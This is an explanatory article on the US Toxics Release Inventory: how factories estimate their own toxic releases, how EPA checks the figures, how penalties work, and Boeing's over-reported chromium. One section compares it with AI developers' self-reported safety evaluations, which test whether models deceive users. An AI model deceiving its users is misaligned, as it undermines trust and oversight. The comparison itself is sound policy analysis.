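# The Toxics Release Inventory as a precedent for unverified self-reported risk data

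## What is the Toxics Release Inventory, and why is it compared with AI safety reports?

The Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) is a public database of the toxic chemicals that American industrial sites release into the air, water and land. Each site calculates its own figures every year and sends them to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the main federal pollution regulator, which publishes them by site and chemical. The first reports covered 1987. Reported totals have since fallen substantially, and other environmental programmes have copied the inventory's approach to disclosure. Researchers still disagree about how much releases really fell and how much publishing the figures contributed. The debate has recently drawn interest beyond environmental policy because companies that build advanced AI also publish risk figures about their own products.

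### Origins

In December 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American chemical company. In 1985 a smaller leak at Union Carbide's site in Institute, West Virginia, made it hard to treat Bhopal as a foreign problem. Congress responded with the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986. Most of the Act is about accidents. It set up state commissions and local committees to plan for chemical emergencies and required the more dangerous facilities to take part.

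The inventory, section 313 of the Act, covers chemicals that factories release routinely, on purpose and mostly within the law. Graham and Miller (2001), in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States*, trace how this reporting requirement got into an emergency-planning bill. In a 1985 newspaper column, David Sarokin and Warren Muir of INFORM, a New York environmental research group, complained that the country had too little data on toxic waste. They also made this case privately to congressional staff. Ronald Outen, a Senate committee staffer, took up the idea and helped draft it as legislation. Senators Robert Stafford, Frank Lautenberg and Lloyd Bentsen did most of the negotiating over its scope. Congress added the requirement at the last minute, and few people noticed.

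Neither EPA nor most environmental groups had pressed for the inventory. Requiring companies to disclose their releases looked weak compared with legal limits backed by penalties, and an overburdened agency would have to process the paperwork. Beierle (2003) writes in *The Benefits and Costs of Environmental Information Disclosure* that the inventory passed with a low profile and low expectations, and that for years EPA saw it as outside its real job of setting and enforcing emissions standards. After the reported totals started to drop, the agency called the inventory "one of the most effective environmental programs ever legislated by Congress".

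The sponsors argued, reasonably, that the conventional approach had not got very far. Congress had passed several laws on toxic pollution in the 1970s. By 1986, according to Graham and Miller, federal regulators had written or negotiated final testing rules for just 26 existing chemicals, and had restricted only one class as an unreasonable risk (chlorofluorocarbons, when used as aerosol propellants). The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, had concluded that nobody had a coherent national picture of where the important toxic chemicals were going. If regulators did not yet know how much each plant was releasing, asking the plants was a reasonable place to start.

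Industry objected to the cost and won an important concession that allows facilities to estimate their releases instead of measuring them.

Section 313(h) of the Act, which EPA quotes in its paperwork for the reporting forms, states its purposes as informing people about releases, helping agencies and researchers gather data, and helping to develop regulations and standards. It does not mention cutting pollution, although the sponsors may well have hoped for that.

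Section 313 also sets no limit on any release. A plant that reports releasing a million pounds of methanol has complied with the section, and a plant that meets the reporting criteria must file even if it releases much less. Any limits come from other statutes, such as the Clean Air Act.

### Who has to report

A facility must report on a chemical if it belongs to a covered industry, has at least ten full-time employees or the equivalent in hours, and handles more than a threshold amount of the chemical in a calendar year. For most chemicals, the reporting threshold is 25,000 pounds if the facility manufactures or processes the chemical, and 10,000 pounds if it "otherwise uses" it.

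A factory with forty workers that uses 12,000 pounds of a listed solvent a year to clean metal parts must report, because the solvent does not end up in anything the factory sells and so counts as "otherwise used". A paint maker that blends the same amount into its product is processing the solvent, which has a higher threshold, and need not report. The thresholds depend on how much of the solvent a facility handles, not how much escapes. A plant that captures nearly all its vapour may therefore have to report a tiny release, while one just under the threshold can release all the solvent it buys without appearing in the database.

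These thresholds would be too high for some chemicals, so EPA sets lower ones for what it calls chemicals of special concern, including lead, mercury and the PFAS family of long-lasting industrial compounds. For dioxins, which are by-products of burning and some chemical processes and are toxic in minute amounts, the threshold is 0.1 gram (EPA, 2025).

The agency can also add or remove chemicals, change the thresholds and bring in new industries, and has done all of these. At first only manufacturers had to report. Other industries, including metal mining and electric power, filed their first reports for 1998, and natural gas processing plants joined for 2022. The list held a little over 600 chemicals when Graham and Miller wrote. By January 2026 it had grown to 799 individual chemicals and 33 chemical categories, according to ChemRadar's *U.S. Toxics Release Inventory is available* (2026).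 Comparing totals across decades therefore requires holding the list and the industries constant.

### What goes on the form

A facility files a separate form for each chemical. The form mainly records yearly quantities, almost always in pounds: how much went into the air through stacks, how much leaked into the air from valves, tanks and open vessels, how much went into rivers and other surface water, and how much went into landfills or injection wells on the site. The facility also reports how much it sent elsewhere, such as to a public sewage works or an outside landfill.

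The term "release" is broader than an outsider would guess. The definition in EPA's *Releases of Chemicals* begins with "spilling, leaking, pumping, pouring, emitting" and also includes disposal on land. A pound of lead compounds in an engineered landfill and a pound of solvent vapour drifting over a school each count as one pound released. The inventory records quantities, so others have to assess the danger.

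Congress expanded the form through the Pollution Prevention Act of 1990. The Act made it national policy to prevent waste at its source where feasible and otherwise, in order of preference, to recycle it, burn it for energy, treat it or, as a last resort, release it. To track progress, section 6607 requires facilities to report not only releases but also how much of each chemical they recycled, burned for energy or treated, on-site or off-site. They must also list what they did to generate less waste, and report separately any waste from one-off events such as accidents. Data on recycling start in 1991.

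These additions let readers compare releases with total waste. According to EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis*, facilities managed 34.6 billion pounds of listed chemicals as waste in 2023. They recycled, burned for energy or treated 90% of it and released the other 10%. A company can therefore reduce its releases without producing any less waste. Graham and Miller found a similar pattern among manufacturers, whose releases fell by 28% between 1991 and 1999 while their total waste rose by 5%. They did not think this was entirely damning, because manufacturing output rose by 48% over the same years.

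A facility may use a shorter form for a chemical if it handled no more than a million pounds of it during the year and its releases and other waste of that chemical totaled no more than 500 pounds. The facility certifies that it met these conditions but doesn't break down the releases and other waste. Facilities can't use this form for chemicals of special concern.

### From estimate to publication

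The TRI reporting cycle is slow. For example, facilities had until July 1, 2024 to calculate their 2023 releases and file their forms through EPA's online software. They could use representative measurements where these were readily available; otherwise, they had to make a "reasonable estimate". EPA's *TRI Data Quality Process* notes that the statutes do not require facilities to monitor their releases. EPA normally makes a preliminary dataset available from July to October, mostly as facilities submitted it, while staff query a selection of odd-looking entries. The agency published the fuller 2023 dataset in October 2024. Its National Analysis, the yearly report on totals and trends, came out on August 21, 2025, almost twenty months after the end of 2023.

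That analysis is still the newest. On November 4, 2026, EPA's *Current Status and Planned Updates of TRI Tools* listed the date of the next analysis as "TBD". Figures for individual facilities were available for 2024, but the main search tools did not yet include 2025 data, although reports for that year had been due in July.

Data on a newly listed chemical takes even longer to appear. According to Water Online's *Businesses Now Required to Track and Disclose Releases of PFHxS* (2026), businesses had to start tracking PFHxS, a PFAS compound with a reporting threshold of 100 pounds, on January 1, 2026. Their first reports are due on July 1, 2027.

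For 2023, EPA counted 21,669 reporting facilities, 88% of them in manufacturing, and 3.3 billion pounds of toxic releases. About two-thirds of that weight went into land disposal, largely at a fairly small number of metal mines.

Whether the total shows progress depends on the starting year. EPA's announcement of the analysis, *New Data Shows Chemical Releases Decline While American Economy Thrives* (2025), cited a 21% fall since 2014. On the same day, *EPA: Chemical pollution climbed in first years of Biden's term* (Borst, 2025) reported from the same analysis that releases had risen by about 2% since 2022 and about 10% since 2021. Both are correct, and both rely on figures that the facilities supplied.

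### The comparison with AI

Companies that train and release advanced AI models (developers) run tests, called evaluations, for dangerous abilities and harmful tendencies. Some evaluations count how many tasks a model can complete, such as breaking into a mock computer network or fixing a laboratory procedure that could help someone make a pathogen. Others look at what a model tends to do, such as whether it deceives its users. The developer publishes the results and describes its safeguards in a document called a system card, usually when it releases the model. Developers began doing this voluntarily, and lawmakers have started to require it. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to summarise their assessments of those risks when they release a new frontier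 model. Disclosure rules also cover more than safety tests. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes disclosure as a key regulatory measure for large AI models, and gives as examples the European Union's AI Act and a separate California law on training data.

AI safety reports resemble the inventory because in both cases the law makes a company publish its own figure for the risk it creates, and the public mostly has to trust the company's method. People who favour such laws can cite the inventory as proof that publication works. Twenty years ago, according to *Rethinking Environmental Disclosure*, legal scholars and regulators were convinced that the inventory had opened a new era, since it seemed to have cut toxic pollution solely by forcing companies to disclose; Beierle and many others repeat the figure of a 46% fall in 11 years. People who distrust AI developers'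 reports can cite the inventory as a warning, because the 46% is a fall in numbers that polluters calculated themselves, under rules that let them estimate, with little outside checking. Both readings can be true, since a plant manager who dislikes seeing the plant near the top of a published list can install better equipment or switch to a calculation method that gives a lower figure, and the reported total falls in either case.

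## How does a factory arrive at the figure it reports?

A plant manager can choose between methods because Congress never required facilities to measure their releases. Most measurements in the inventory were therefore taken for some other purpose. EPA explains that some facilities monitor a chemical because an unrelated regulation or company policy requires it, and that they often reuse those data for their TRI forms. A plant that has never tested its chimney for toluene can calculate the release instead, and can keep doing so every year.

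EPA largely leaves companies to decide what counts as a "reasonable estimate", according to ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom. Todd Cloud, a consultant who has worked for both industry and environmental groups, told its reporters that the data are often "80% math and 20% art". The work doesn't take very long. EPA's *Toxic Chemical Release Inventory Reporting Forms and Instructions* (2015) puts the average at 35.71 hours a year for a facility reporting on one chemical, which is less than a working week. (The two decimal places are EPA's.)

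The facility also has to declare how it got its number. For chemicals sent to a public sewage works, for example, the federal rule reprinted in J. J. Keller's *Toxic chemical release reporting form and instructions* asks for an estimate and "an indication of the basis of the estimate". On EPA's form this is a code of one or two characters. Sphera's *Determination Methods*, a help page for reporting software, lists six:

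| Code | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|
| M1 | Continuous monitoring |
| M2 | Periodic or random monitoring |
| C | Mass balance |
| E1 | Published emission factors |
| E2 | Site-specific emission factors |
| O | Other approaches, such as engineering calculations |

These codes are public, as EPA (2018) points out, but they identify only the type of method. "E1" beside a figure means that the plant multiplied some quantity by a published average. The code doesn't specify which average the plant used or how well it assumed its filters were working. EPA does not require facilities to disclose the calculation itself, although ProPublica found that Oregon's state regulator does.

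### Measurement

A continuous monitor (M1) sits in a stack and reads the concentration of a chemical in the escaping gas. Multiplying the concentration by the flow of gas gives pounds per hour, and adding up the hours gives the year's release. EPA officials consider this the most reliable method, according to GAO's *EPA Should Improve Oversight of Emissions Reporting by Large Facilities* (2001). (GAO, then the General Accounting Office, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

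Continuous monitors are rare for toxic chemicals. Most coal-burning power stations have to use them for certain pollutants, such as sulphur dioxide. But *Improvements in Air Toxics Emissions Data Needed to Conduct Residual Risk Assessments* (2007), a review by the EPA's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General, cites EPA staff as saying that none of the national technology standards for toxic air pollutants required them. Some of the reasons are sound. ProPublica notes that some instruments cost too much or cannot detect very low concentrations, and a monitor in a stack can't detect leaks from a valve elsewhere on the site.

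A stack test (M2) is less demanding. Engineers sample the gas, usually for a few hours, and scale the result up to a year. Suppose they measure 2 pounds an hour escaping past a control device that catches 98% of the chemical, and the plant runs for 8,000 hours a year. The plant reports 16,000 pounds. If the device breaks down for 200 of those hours, the full 100 pounds an hour escapes, for a total of 20,000 pounds, more than the plant releases in the rest of the year. Unless somebody adds the breakdown to the calculation, the plant still reports 16,000 pounds.

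EPA officials told GAO that facilities also commonly tested under optimal conditions, such as shortly after buying or servicing the control equipment. Even so, a test can be much more accurate than the estimate it replaces. A small steel mill that GAO staff visited with a state inspector had estimated that one of its furnaces emitted 31 tons of nitrogen oxides in 1998. A test in 1999 gave a figure of 94 tons.

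### Mass balance

Mass balance (C) relies on the fact that a chemical which enters a plant has to end up somewhere. The plant takes the amount that came in, subtracts everything it can account for, and reports the remainder as released. Say a paint factory takes in 500,000 pounds of a solvent in a year, sells 480,000 pounds of it inside the paint and recovers 15,000 pounds for reuse:

500,000 − 480,000 − 15,000 = 5,000 pounds released

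This method requires no measurements at the chimney, and the purchase and sales records already exist. But the result is sensitive to small errors because the release is a small difference between large numbers. If the paint holds 1% less solvent than the factory thinks (475,200 pounds instead of 480,000), another 4,800 pounds has escaped, and the true release is 9,800 pounds, 96% more than the 5,000 the factory reported. If the paint holds 1% more, the true release is only 200 pounds. An error of 1% is easy to make, since a scale might be slightly off, a laboratory might misjudge the solvent content of a few batches, or the level in a storage tank might change between the start and end of the year.

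The factory will notice some of these errors and miss others. If it overstates the solvent in its paint by a little more than 1%, the calculated release is negative and somebody will presumably recheck it. An understatement of the same size gives a release of about 10,000 pounds, which looks ordinary.

The method is much more accurate when most of the chemical escapes. If a plant cleans metal parts with 12,000 pounds of solvent and loses 11,000 pounds to the air, a 1% error in its purchase figure causes an error of only about 1% in its release estimate.

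Sierra Club (2023), an environmental campaign group, relays EPA's warning that a balance must include every input and output as precisely as possible. Omitting an input or output can cause a much larger error than measuring it imprecisely. ProPublica found that Boeing's plant in Portland, Oregon, reported thousands of pounds of chromium releases because it counted the chromium materials it bought without subtracting what stayed on the aircraft parts or in its pollution controls.

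### Emission factors

An emission factor is an average amount of pollutant per unit of activity, which usually comes from tests at other plants. To use one, a facility needs only to know how much of the activity it carried out. GAO gives the example of an industrial boiler, for which the factor is 5 pounds of carbon monoxide per thousand gallons of oil. A plant that burns 3,000 gallons a day puts its emissions at 15 pounds a day. If the factor describes uncontrolled emissions and the plant has control equipment, the calculation needs another term for the share that the equipment catches:

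release = activity × factor × (1 − control efficiency)

If a plant processes 10,000 tons of material a year and the emission factor is 2 pounds per ton, it would release 20,000 pounds without controls. If the plant assumes that its filter catches 98% of the pollutant, the formula gives 20,000 × 0.02 = 400 pounds. At an assumed 95%, it gives 20,000 × 0.05 = 1,000 pounds. An engineer might defend either assumption for the same filter, but the second estimate is two and a half times the first because it assumes that 5% of the pollutant gets through instead of 2%.

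A figure calculated this way changes only when the plant changes one of the three inputs. If production rises by a tenth, so does the reported release. If a filter tears and nobody revises the assumed efficiency, the actual release rises but the reported figure stays the same. A plant that maintains its equipment unusually well doesn't report a lower release as a result, unless it runs its own tests and derives a site-specific factor (E2). EPA notes that some facilities do this to make their data more accurate.

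### Engineering calculations

Code O covers formulas from physics and chemistry, and any method the other codes don't cover. To estimate how much vapour escapes from a storage tank, for instance, an engineer might start with the tank's size, how readily the liquid evaporates at the local temperature, and how often the plant refills the tank, since each refill pushes vapour out.

Trade associations supply some of these calculations ready-made. The American Chemistry Council offers spreadsheets for MDI and TDI, two ingredients of polyurethane. A facility enters its own data, and the spreadsheet estimates losses from storage tanks and leaks in both open and enclosed processes.

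Sierra Club fairly describes engineering calculations as ultimately "assumptions or judgments", but the other methods require judgement too. Someone has to decide whether a stack test was representative and which published factor suits the plant. An engineering calculation that uses a sound formula and good local data could easily be more accurate than an estimate based on a poor factor.

### Which methods do factories use most?

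Synapse Energy Economics' *Coming Clean on Industrial Emissions* (2023), which Sierra Club commissioned, covers 215 American plants making steel, metallurgical coke, cement and aluminium. According to Sierra Club's summary, engineering calculations were the most common basis for these plants' toxic release figures and continuous monitoring was the least common. Sierra Club takes this as a reason to doubt the figures. It may be one, but the code for engineering calculations, O, is also the miscellaneous code, so its frequent use is hard to interpret. The study's own grades for the reliability of the air data were B for steel, aluminium and cement, and C for coke.

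The counts for industry as a whole are more than twenty years old and come from databases of air emissions that overlap with the TRI. GAO reported in 2001 that direct measurement, meaning monitors and stack tests, accounted for about 4% of emissions determinations nationwide, emission factors for about 80%, and other indirect methods for 16%. These percentages cover small and large facilities, and each determination counts once, whether it concerns a few pounds or a thousand tons. Measurement covers a larger share of some pollutants by weight. Monitors supplied less than 5% of determinations, but the power companies required to use them emitted about 65% of the country's sulphur dioxide in 1998.

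Toxic pollutants are another matter. EPA's National Emissions Inventory combines data from states, industry and the TRI itself, and has a field for the method behind each figure. The Inspector General's 2007 review tabulated this field for 1.8 million records of toxic air emissions from 2002. It was blank for 57% of them. Among the records with a method, the shares work out as follows:

| Method | Share of records | Share of tons |
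|---|---|---|
| Emission factors | 85% | 65% |
| Mass balance | 6% | 15% |
| Engineering judgement | 4% | 12% |
| Measurement | 3% | 7% |
| Other | 2% | 1% |

Facilities seem to take more trouble over their larger releases, but measurement still accounted for only about 7% of releases by weight. The exact percentages are uncertain. The blank records held 39% of all the tons, so they could shift the shares considerably. Some of the emission factors were site-specific and may have come from tests at the plant. The share for engineering judgement may also be too large. EPA found in 2018 that TRI figures carried over into the national inventory were given that label whatever method the facility had used, and the same thing may have happened in 2002.

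Still, only very large corrections would turn this into a database of measurements. Oregon Department of Environmental Quality's *EPA Toxic Release Inventory* tells residents that TRI figures are "not actual measurements" but calculations by the facilities. That is slightly too strong, since a few do come from monitors and tests, but a reader is right to assume it about any figure without an M beside it.

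### How good are the emission factors?

The accuracy of many air figures depends on the quality of the emission factors behind them, which EPA grades from A (excellent) to E (poor). The grade reflects how reliable the underlying tests were, how many plants they covered, whether those plants were chosen at random, and how much emissions varied between them. According to GAO, EPA had 16,599 factors in October 1999. About 20% had an A or a B, 9% had a C, 46% had a D or an E, and the remaining 25% had no grade.

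Even a factor with a good grade can be inaccurate for a particular plant. EPA gave a B to its factor for particulate matter from one refinery process, 45 pounds per thousand barrels of feedstock, but the tests behind that average ranged from 7 pounds to 150. If they used the factor, a refinery at the bottom of the range would overstate its emissions more than sixfold, and one at the top would report less than a third of what it emitted.

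The Inspector General found that the share of factors graded D or E rose from 56% in 1996 to 62% in 2004. GAO's 1999 figure is 61% when ungraded factors are excluded, so the two sources seem to agree. The share may have risen because EPA added new factors based on little evidence, not because old factors got worse.

EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Can Improve Emissions Factors Development and Management* (2006) credits the agency with some progress in developing emissions factors and estimates that about 80% of emissions reporting nationally relied on them. According to ProPublica, the audit also concluded that factors had "significantly underestimated" pollution from several industries, and some factories may be releasing twice what the calculation predicts. In October 2007, a year and a half later, the Office of Inspector General reported that the agency had still not completed the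 corrections it had agreed to make. However, representatives of six of the eight facilities that the auditors contacted said that better factors, more monitoring or both had made their estimates more accurate.

How much harm a rough emission factor does depends on how people use the figures. If the factor is a fair average, overestimates at some plants offset underestimates at others, so a national total might be quite accurate even though nearly every plant's own figure is wrong. If the factor is too low, the total will be too low as well. But the main attraction of the TRI is its figures for individual plants, which let people look up the one near them and compare it with others. According to the Inspector General, EPA recommends against using emission factors for site-specific estimates.

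EPA still accepts emission factors as a basis for a reasonable estimate in the TRI, but it has been stricter about them in other settings. An enforcement official told GAO that facilities could use them to prepare emissions reports but not to demonstrate compliance with emissions limits. In 1998 EPA issued guidance that an emission factor was not adequate monitoring unless it came from the unit being monitored. A federal appeals court set the guidance aside in 2000 because EPA had in effect changed a regulation without following the required procedure. In 2020, ProPublica reported, EPA warned that many factors should "only be used as a last resort".

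The published figures don't include a range to show this uncertainty. In 2007, the Inspector General found that EPA had not quantified the uncertainty of the various methods, even for its own national inventory. Someone who looks up a plant and finds 400 pounds cannot tell whether the true amount is probably between 390 and 410 pounds or between 100 and 1,000.

### Aluminium smelters

Primary aluminium smelters, which make the metal from ore, show what can happen when an industry that has relied on emission factors starts to measure. Their emissions include hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas, and polycyclic aromatic hydrocarbons, several of which are carcinogens. The Inspector General's 2007 review examined smelters alongside oil refineries and paper mills. Federal standards required smelters to monitor the toxic pollutants themselves, but required refineries and paper mills to monitor only processes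 or substitute pollutants.

Managers at two smelters told the auditors that the factors for hydrogen fluoride had given figures that were too low before the standard took effect. Two plants are a small sample, and the review doesn't give the size of the error. But the managers had no obvious reason to invent a flaw in their own industry's past reports.

Two smelters with the same emissions could therefore have reported different amounts if one had tested and the other had used the factor, or if they had chosen different factors. Smelters use two main kinds of cell, and EPA (2020) notes that "prebaked" cells, whose carbon electrodes go through a furnace before use, emit fewer organic compounds than the older Soderberg design. A factor averaged across both would overstate these emissions for prebaked plants and understate them for Soderberg plants.

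The bias in the old factors also makes the industry's improvement harder to judge. In the national inventory, combined emissions of hydrogen fluoride and the aromatic compounds fell by 37% between 1990 and 2002, short of the 50% that EPA had expected from the standard. If the 1990 figure for hydrogen fluoride was too low, the smelters' real reduction may have been larger than the reported one. In 2007, after comments from the industry, EPA was planning to revise the 2002 figures.

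## Who checks the figures, and what happens when one is wrong?

The managers of the two smelters learned that their old factors were too low after a separate federal standard required them to monitor. The TRI does not require monitoring. EPA checks the forms in several ways, but nearly all of these checks compare one reported figure with another, such as last year's figure, a different line on the same form, or a number the company gave another office. Strict verification, in which someone other than the reporter tests a figure against evidence the reporter does not control, is uncommon.

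### Before the form reaches EPA

Since 2013 facilities have had to file through EPA's online software, TRI-MEweb. EPA credits it with preventing many of the errors that were common on paper forms, and it prompts users to recheck entries that look wrong. On paper, facilities sometimes left boxes blank or gave a registry number that belonged to a different chemical. Software is good at catching such mistakes, but it can't check whether the plant's assumptions are true.

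A company official must then certify the form. An older EPA page, *TRI Data Quality Program Information*, specifies that this official must be a senior manager, owner or operator. Having to sign may well lead that person to ask how the staff got the number, but the signature itself adds no evidence that the number is correct.

When forms came on paper, EPA's typists could also introduce errors, so the agency sent each facility a copy of its data to confirm. An EPA text reposted by MapCruzin describes a review of 3% of the records for 1994, in which data entry was more than 99.9% accurate, up from 97.5% for 1987. These rates measure only how accurately the forms were typed, so a release estimate that was half the true amount would have counted as accurate if it was copied correctly.

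### EPA's two rounds of queries

The first round of checks comes just after the July 1 deadline and is meant to fix the errors that matter most to the National Analysis. Staff contact facilities whose releases or other waste changed most since the previous year, those with the largest releases to air or water, and those with high or sharply changed scores on EPA's risk-screening model. They also follow up with facilities that filed last year but not this year.

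The second round, in the spring, looks for odder patterns. A plant might keep a large amount of a volatile chemical on site but report almost no release to the air, or it might report exactly the same quantity several years in a row. A test for sudden jumps can expose a misplaced decimal point, and a test for identical figures can suggest that somebody copied last year's form. But if a plant has used a factor half the right size since 1987, its figures will rise and fall with production just as accurate ones would, so neither test will catch the error.

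Staff also use the spring round to compare the forms with records from other programmes, which EPA's *TRI Connections* describes. These comparisons vary a lot in what they can prove:

- **Air.** The National Emissions Inventory includes some figures taken from the TRI itself, so agreement between the two may only mean that both contain the same estimate.
- **Water.** Facilities with discharge permits report periodically on the pollutants they put into rivers. They write these reports themselves, but the permits impose monitoring requirements, so the comparison can bring in real measurements.
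- **Chemicals on site.** Facilities tell state and local emergency planners what they store. A large stock of a listed chemical may mean that a TRI form is missing.
- **Hazardous waste.** Electronic shipping records name both the sender and the recipient. If one company's record shows a listed chemical going to another company, EPA can ask the second why it didn't report that chemical. This is verification in the strict sense, but only for waste that leaves the site.

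In the two rounds for 2023, EPA found almost 2,000 potential problems, about 40% of them through comparisons with other programmes. Facilities responded with roughly 1,000 revisions or late reports and withdrew about 50 forms. In the mid-2010s they filed a little over 80,000 forms a year. If that number has not changed much, EPA raised about one query for every forty forms. Many of the queries that led to no correction presumably ended with the facility explaining the figure or insisting it was right.

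EPA says in *TRI Data Considerations* that this review helps ensure that the National Analysis is based on accurate and complete information. The agency has a reasonable case. A small number of facilities account for much of the total weight, so checking the biggest figures first protects the national total with relatively little work. Staff also can't order a plant to install a monitor. They can ask to see the calculations, which facilities must keep for three years, but redoing 80,000 of these a year would be an enormous job.

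The evidence on completeness is better still. In *Data Used for Annual Toxics Release Inventory National Analysis Are 99 Percent Complete* (2020), the EPA Office of Inspector General praises how staff pursue late filers. For each year from 2013 to 2017, between 800 and 2,000 facilities filed after the July deadline but before EPA froze the data in mid-October, and their forms accounted for about 5% of all reported releases. Forms filed after the freeze accounted for less than 0.5%. However, the "99 percent" in the title is a share of the releases that facilities eventually reported. The auditors did not try to find out how many facilities should have filed but never did.

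### Site surveys

EPA has sometimes visited plants to examine how they calculate their figures. Its archived web page *TRI Data Quality Reports* describes voluntary, confidential site surveys that the agency runs "from time to time", and lists reports covering 1994 to 1996.

For 1994 and 1995, surveyors visited plants in six industries. They worked out which listed chemicals exceeded a reporting threshold at each plant and compared the result with the forms that the plant had filed. *Threshold Determinations*, the chapter of EPA's report that covers this exercise, gives the errors as a share of all the listed chemicals that the plants used:

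| Industry (year) | Required form missing | Unnecessary form filed | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture (1994) | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Rubber and plastics (1994) | 2% | 0% | 2% |
| Paint (1994) | 5% | 2% | 7% |
| Inorganic chemicals (1994) | 8% | 8% | 16% |
| Paper (1995) | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Organic chemicals (1995) | 1% | 11% | 12% |

These percentages make reporting look slightly better than it was, because they include chemicals that plants used in small amounts and correctly left out. In inorganic chemicals, 51% of the listed chemicals needed a form and plants failed to file one for 8%, so about one required form in six was missing. The share was about the same for paint makers (5% out of 31%).

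Most of the mistakes seem to have been innocent. One paint maker reported its xylene but didn't notice on the supplier's data sheet that the product was 15% ethylbenzene, which needed its own form. A consultant for a plastics manufacturer prepared forms for the same chemicals every year without checking whether others had crossed the threshold, and missed toluene when the plant began using more of it. Some plants reported more than they had to, out of caution. An organic chemicals plant knew its xylene had dropped below the threshold but reported it anyway, because it feared stopping might trigger an audit.

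The surveyors found that industries that usually calculated their annual quantities made fewer errors than those that often just assumed they were over the threshold. But the results come from plants that agreed to a visit, and the surveyors relied on the plants' own records and staff. The error rates also cover only whether a form was due, so a plant with no errors could still have reported a tenth of what it released.

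### Penalties and corrections

The law originally allowed a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation, and each day a violation continues can count as another violation. Adjusted for inflation, the maximum listed in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, is $71,545.

In practice EPA works out penalties from a grid in its *Enforcement Response Policy for Section 313 of the Emergency Planning Community Right-to-Know Act* (1992), which it has amended several times. The 2017 version sets these starting amounts for a company with at least 50 employees and $10 million in sales, at a facility that handled at least ten times the threshold amount of the chemical:

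| Violation | Starting penalty |
|---|---|
| Form at least a year late | $40,779 |
| Failure to keep the required records | $32,623 |
| Error in the data that EPA discovers | $24,467 |
| Error that the company discloses after November 30 of the year the form was due | $8,156 |
| Error that the company discloses by November 30 | $3,262 |

Penalties apply separately to each chemical, facility and year, so they can add up quickly for a company that has ignored the programme, but they are small for one bad figure at a large plant. The penalty for losing the records is sensibly higher than the penalty for getting the figure wrong, since otherwise a company with a dubious calculation would benefit from throwing it away.

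The discounts for owning up also make sense, because a company facing the full penalty for correcting an error might keep quiet. EPA generally takes no action over a revision based on information or a better method that wasn't available when the facility first filed. Facilities can revise old forms at any time, and EPA encourages them to do so when they have more accurate data. Revisions can catch errors that no outsider would find, but the company decides which past figures to recheck. Several facilities, for instance, revised their ethylene oxide figures after EPA concluded that the gas was much more carcinogenic than it had thought.

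Proving that a figure is wrong is harder than the grid suggests. The policy defines data errors largely as failures of method, such as not making a reasonable estimate or not using readily available information. EPA therefore has to show that the plant calculated badly, usually without a measurement to start from. It does not have to show intent, because the policy does not reduce penalties for ignorance.

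Section 313 has no criminal penalties, but prosecutors can use 18 U.S.C. 1001, the general law against false statements to the federal government, to charge anyone who deliberately falsifies the records or knowingly fails to file.

### Whom does EPA penalise?

EPA enforcement has mostly targeted companies that didn't file. *Fetal Exposures to Toxic Releases and Infant Health* (Currie and Schmieder, 2008) reports that the agency carried out more than 3,200 inspections in the programme's first five years and fined 683 facilities for failure to report. ProPublica reported in 2021 that penalties were still almost always for missing reports and seldom for wrong amounts. Former regulators told its journalists that proving misreporting wasn't worth the huge effort involved.

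"Almost always" leaves some exceptions. EPA's *TRI Compliance and Enforcement*, last updated in July 2025, links to six press releases from 2024. The titles of two concern inaccurate reporting, one about All American Asphalt and one about COIM USA. The latest of the six, EPA (2024), announced settlements with companies in the Southeast over their TRI reports and their inventories of stored chemicals. EPA doesn't issue a press release for every case, and the page gives no totals, so this list can't show how the balance has changed since 2021.

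Starting with missing forms makes some sense, because they are easier to prove than wrong figures and there have been many of them. EPA's *EPCRA Enforcement Results* describes a campaign on nitrate compounds in which nearly 600 companies agreed to audit themselves. The share of expected reports on these chemicals that companies filed rose from 60% to 98%.

More recent searches have found less noncompliance. EPA looked for facilities that had filed accident-prevention plans for dangerous chemicals but no TRI forms for 2011 to 2015. Only 4% of the suspect facilities were breaking the rules, according to EPA Office of Inspector General's *Analysis of Toxics Release Inventory Data Identifies Few Noncompliant Facilities* (2017). This is not the rate for all facilities, and the search would have missed any company that had filed nothing under either programme.

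*Noncompliance in Environmental Reporting* (Brehm and Hamilton, 1996) studied whether companies that fail to file know they are breaking the law, using facilities in Minnesota in 1991. Researchers normally see only the violators who get caught. If inspectors prefer to visit large plants, most of the known violators will be large, even if the typical violator is a small workshop. Brehm and Hamilton therefore used a statistical model that jointly estimated whether the law covered a facility, whether the facility broke it, and whether anyone detected the violation.

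Factors associated with not knowing about the rules explained violations better than factors associated with evading them. The violators tended to be small facilities that released or transferred small amounts, and Currie and Schmieder note that counting them made little difference to the TRI totals. The omissions therefore matter little to people who use the totals, but they may matter to someone who lives next to one of the missing plants. The finding about ignorance of the rules can't be extended to companies that report too low a figure, because they know that the programme exists.

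### Boeing's plant in Portland

The chromium figures from Boeing's factory in Portland, Oregon, which makes metal parts for airliners, show what can happen when EPA's checks do catch an error. The factory reported releasing 164 pounds of chromium compounds into the air for 2015, almost twelve times as much (1,954 pounds) for 2016, and 5,556 pounds for 2017. The figure stayed at about that level for the next two years.

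Hexavalent chromium causes lung cancer, while trivalent chromium is not a known carcinogen, but the TRI reporting form combines them. EPA therefore has to assume a split in its risk model. For one aircraft factory, it assumed that about a fifth of the chromium was hexavalent, which gave estimated hexavalent releases of 1,167 pounds for 2017. ProPublica was using EPA's modelled data to map cancer risk from industrial air pollution, and its first, unpublished analysis showed one of the country's worst hot spots in eastern Portland, with several elementary schools downwind.

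A ProPublica reporter interviewed 39 people, including workers at the plant, and none of them had heard of the increase. An old EPA survey had found that chrome-plating shops, including the one at this plant, emitted an average of about a pound of chromium a year. Boeing told Oregon's environmental regulator that it released 0.53 pounds of hexavalent chromium in 2016, but applying EPA's assumed hexavalent share to the federal figure for that year gives about 400 pounds.

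Oregon, which reviews companies' calculations much more strictly than EPA does, supplied stack tests and detailed workings to support the lower figure. Five air-quality scientists checked these at ProPublica's request. The higher figure came from the faulty mass balance described earlier, which Boeing had started using in 2016. When ProPublica presented this to Boeing, the company agreed that it had over-reported and said it would submit amended forms.

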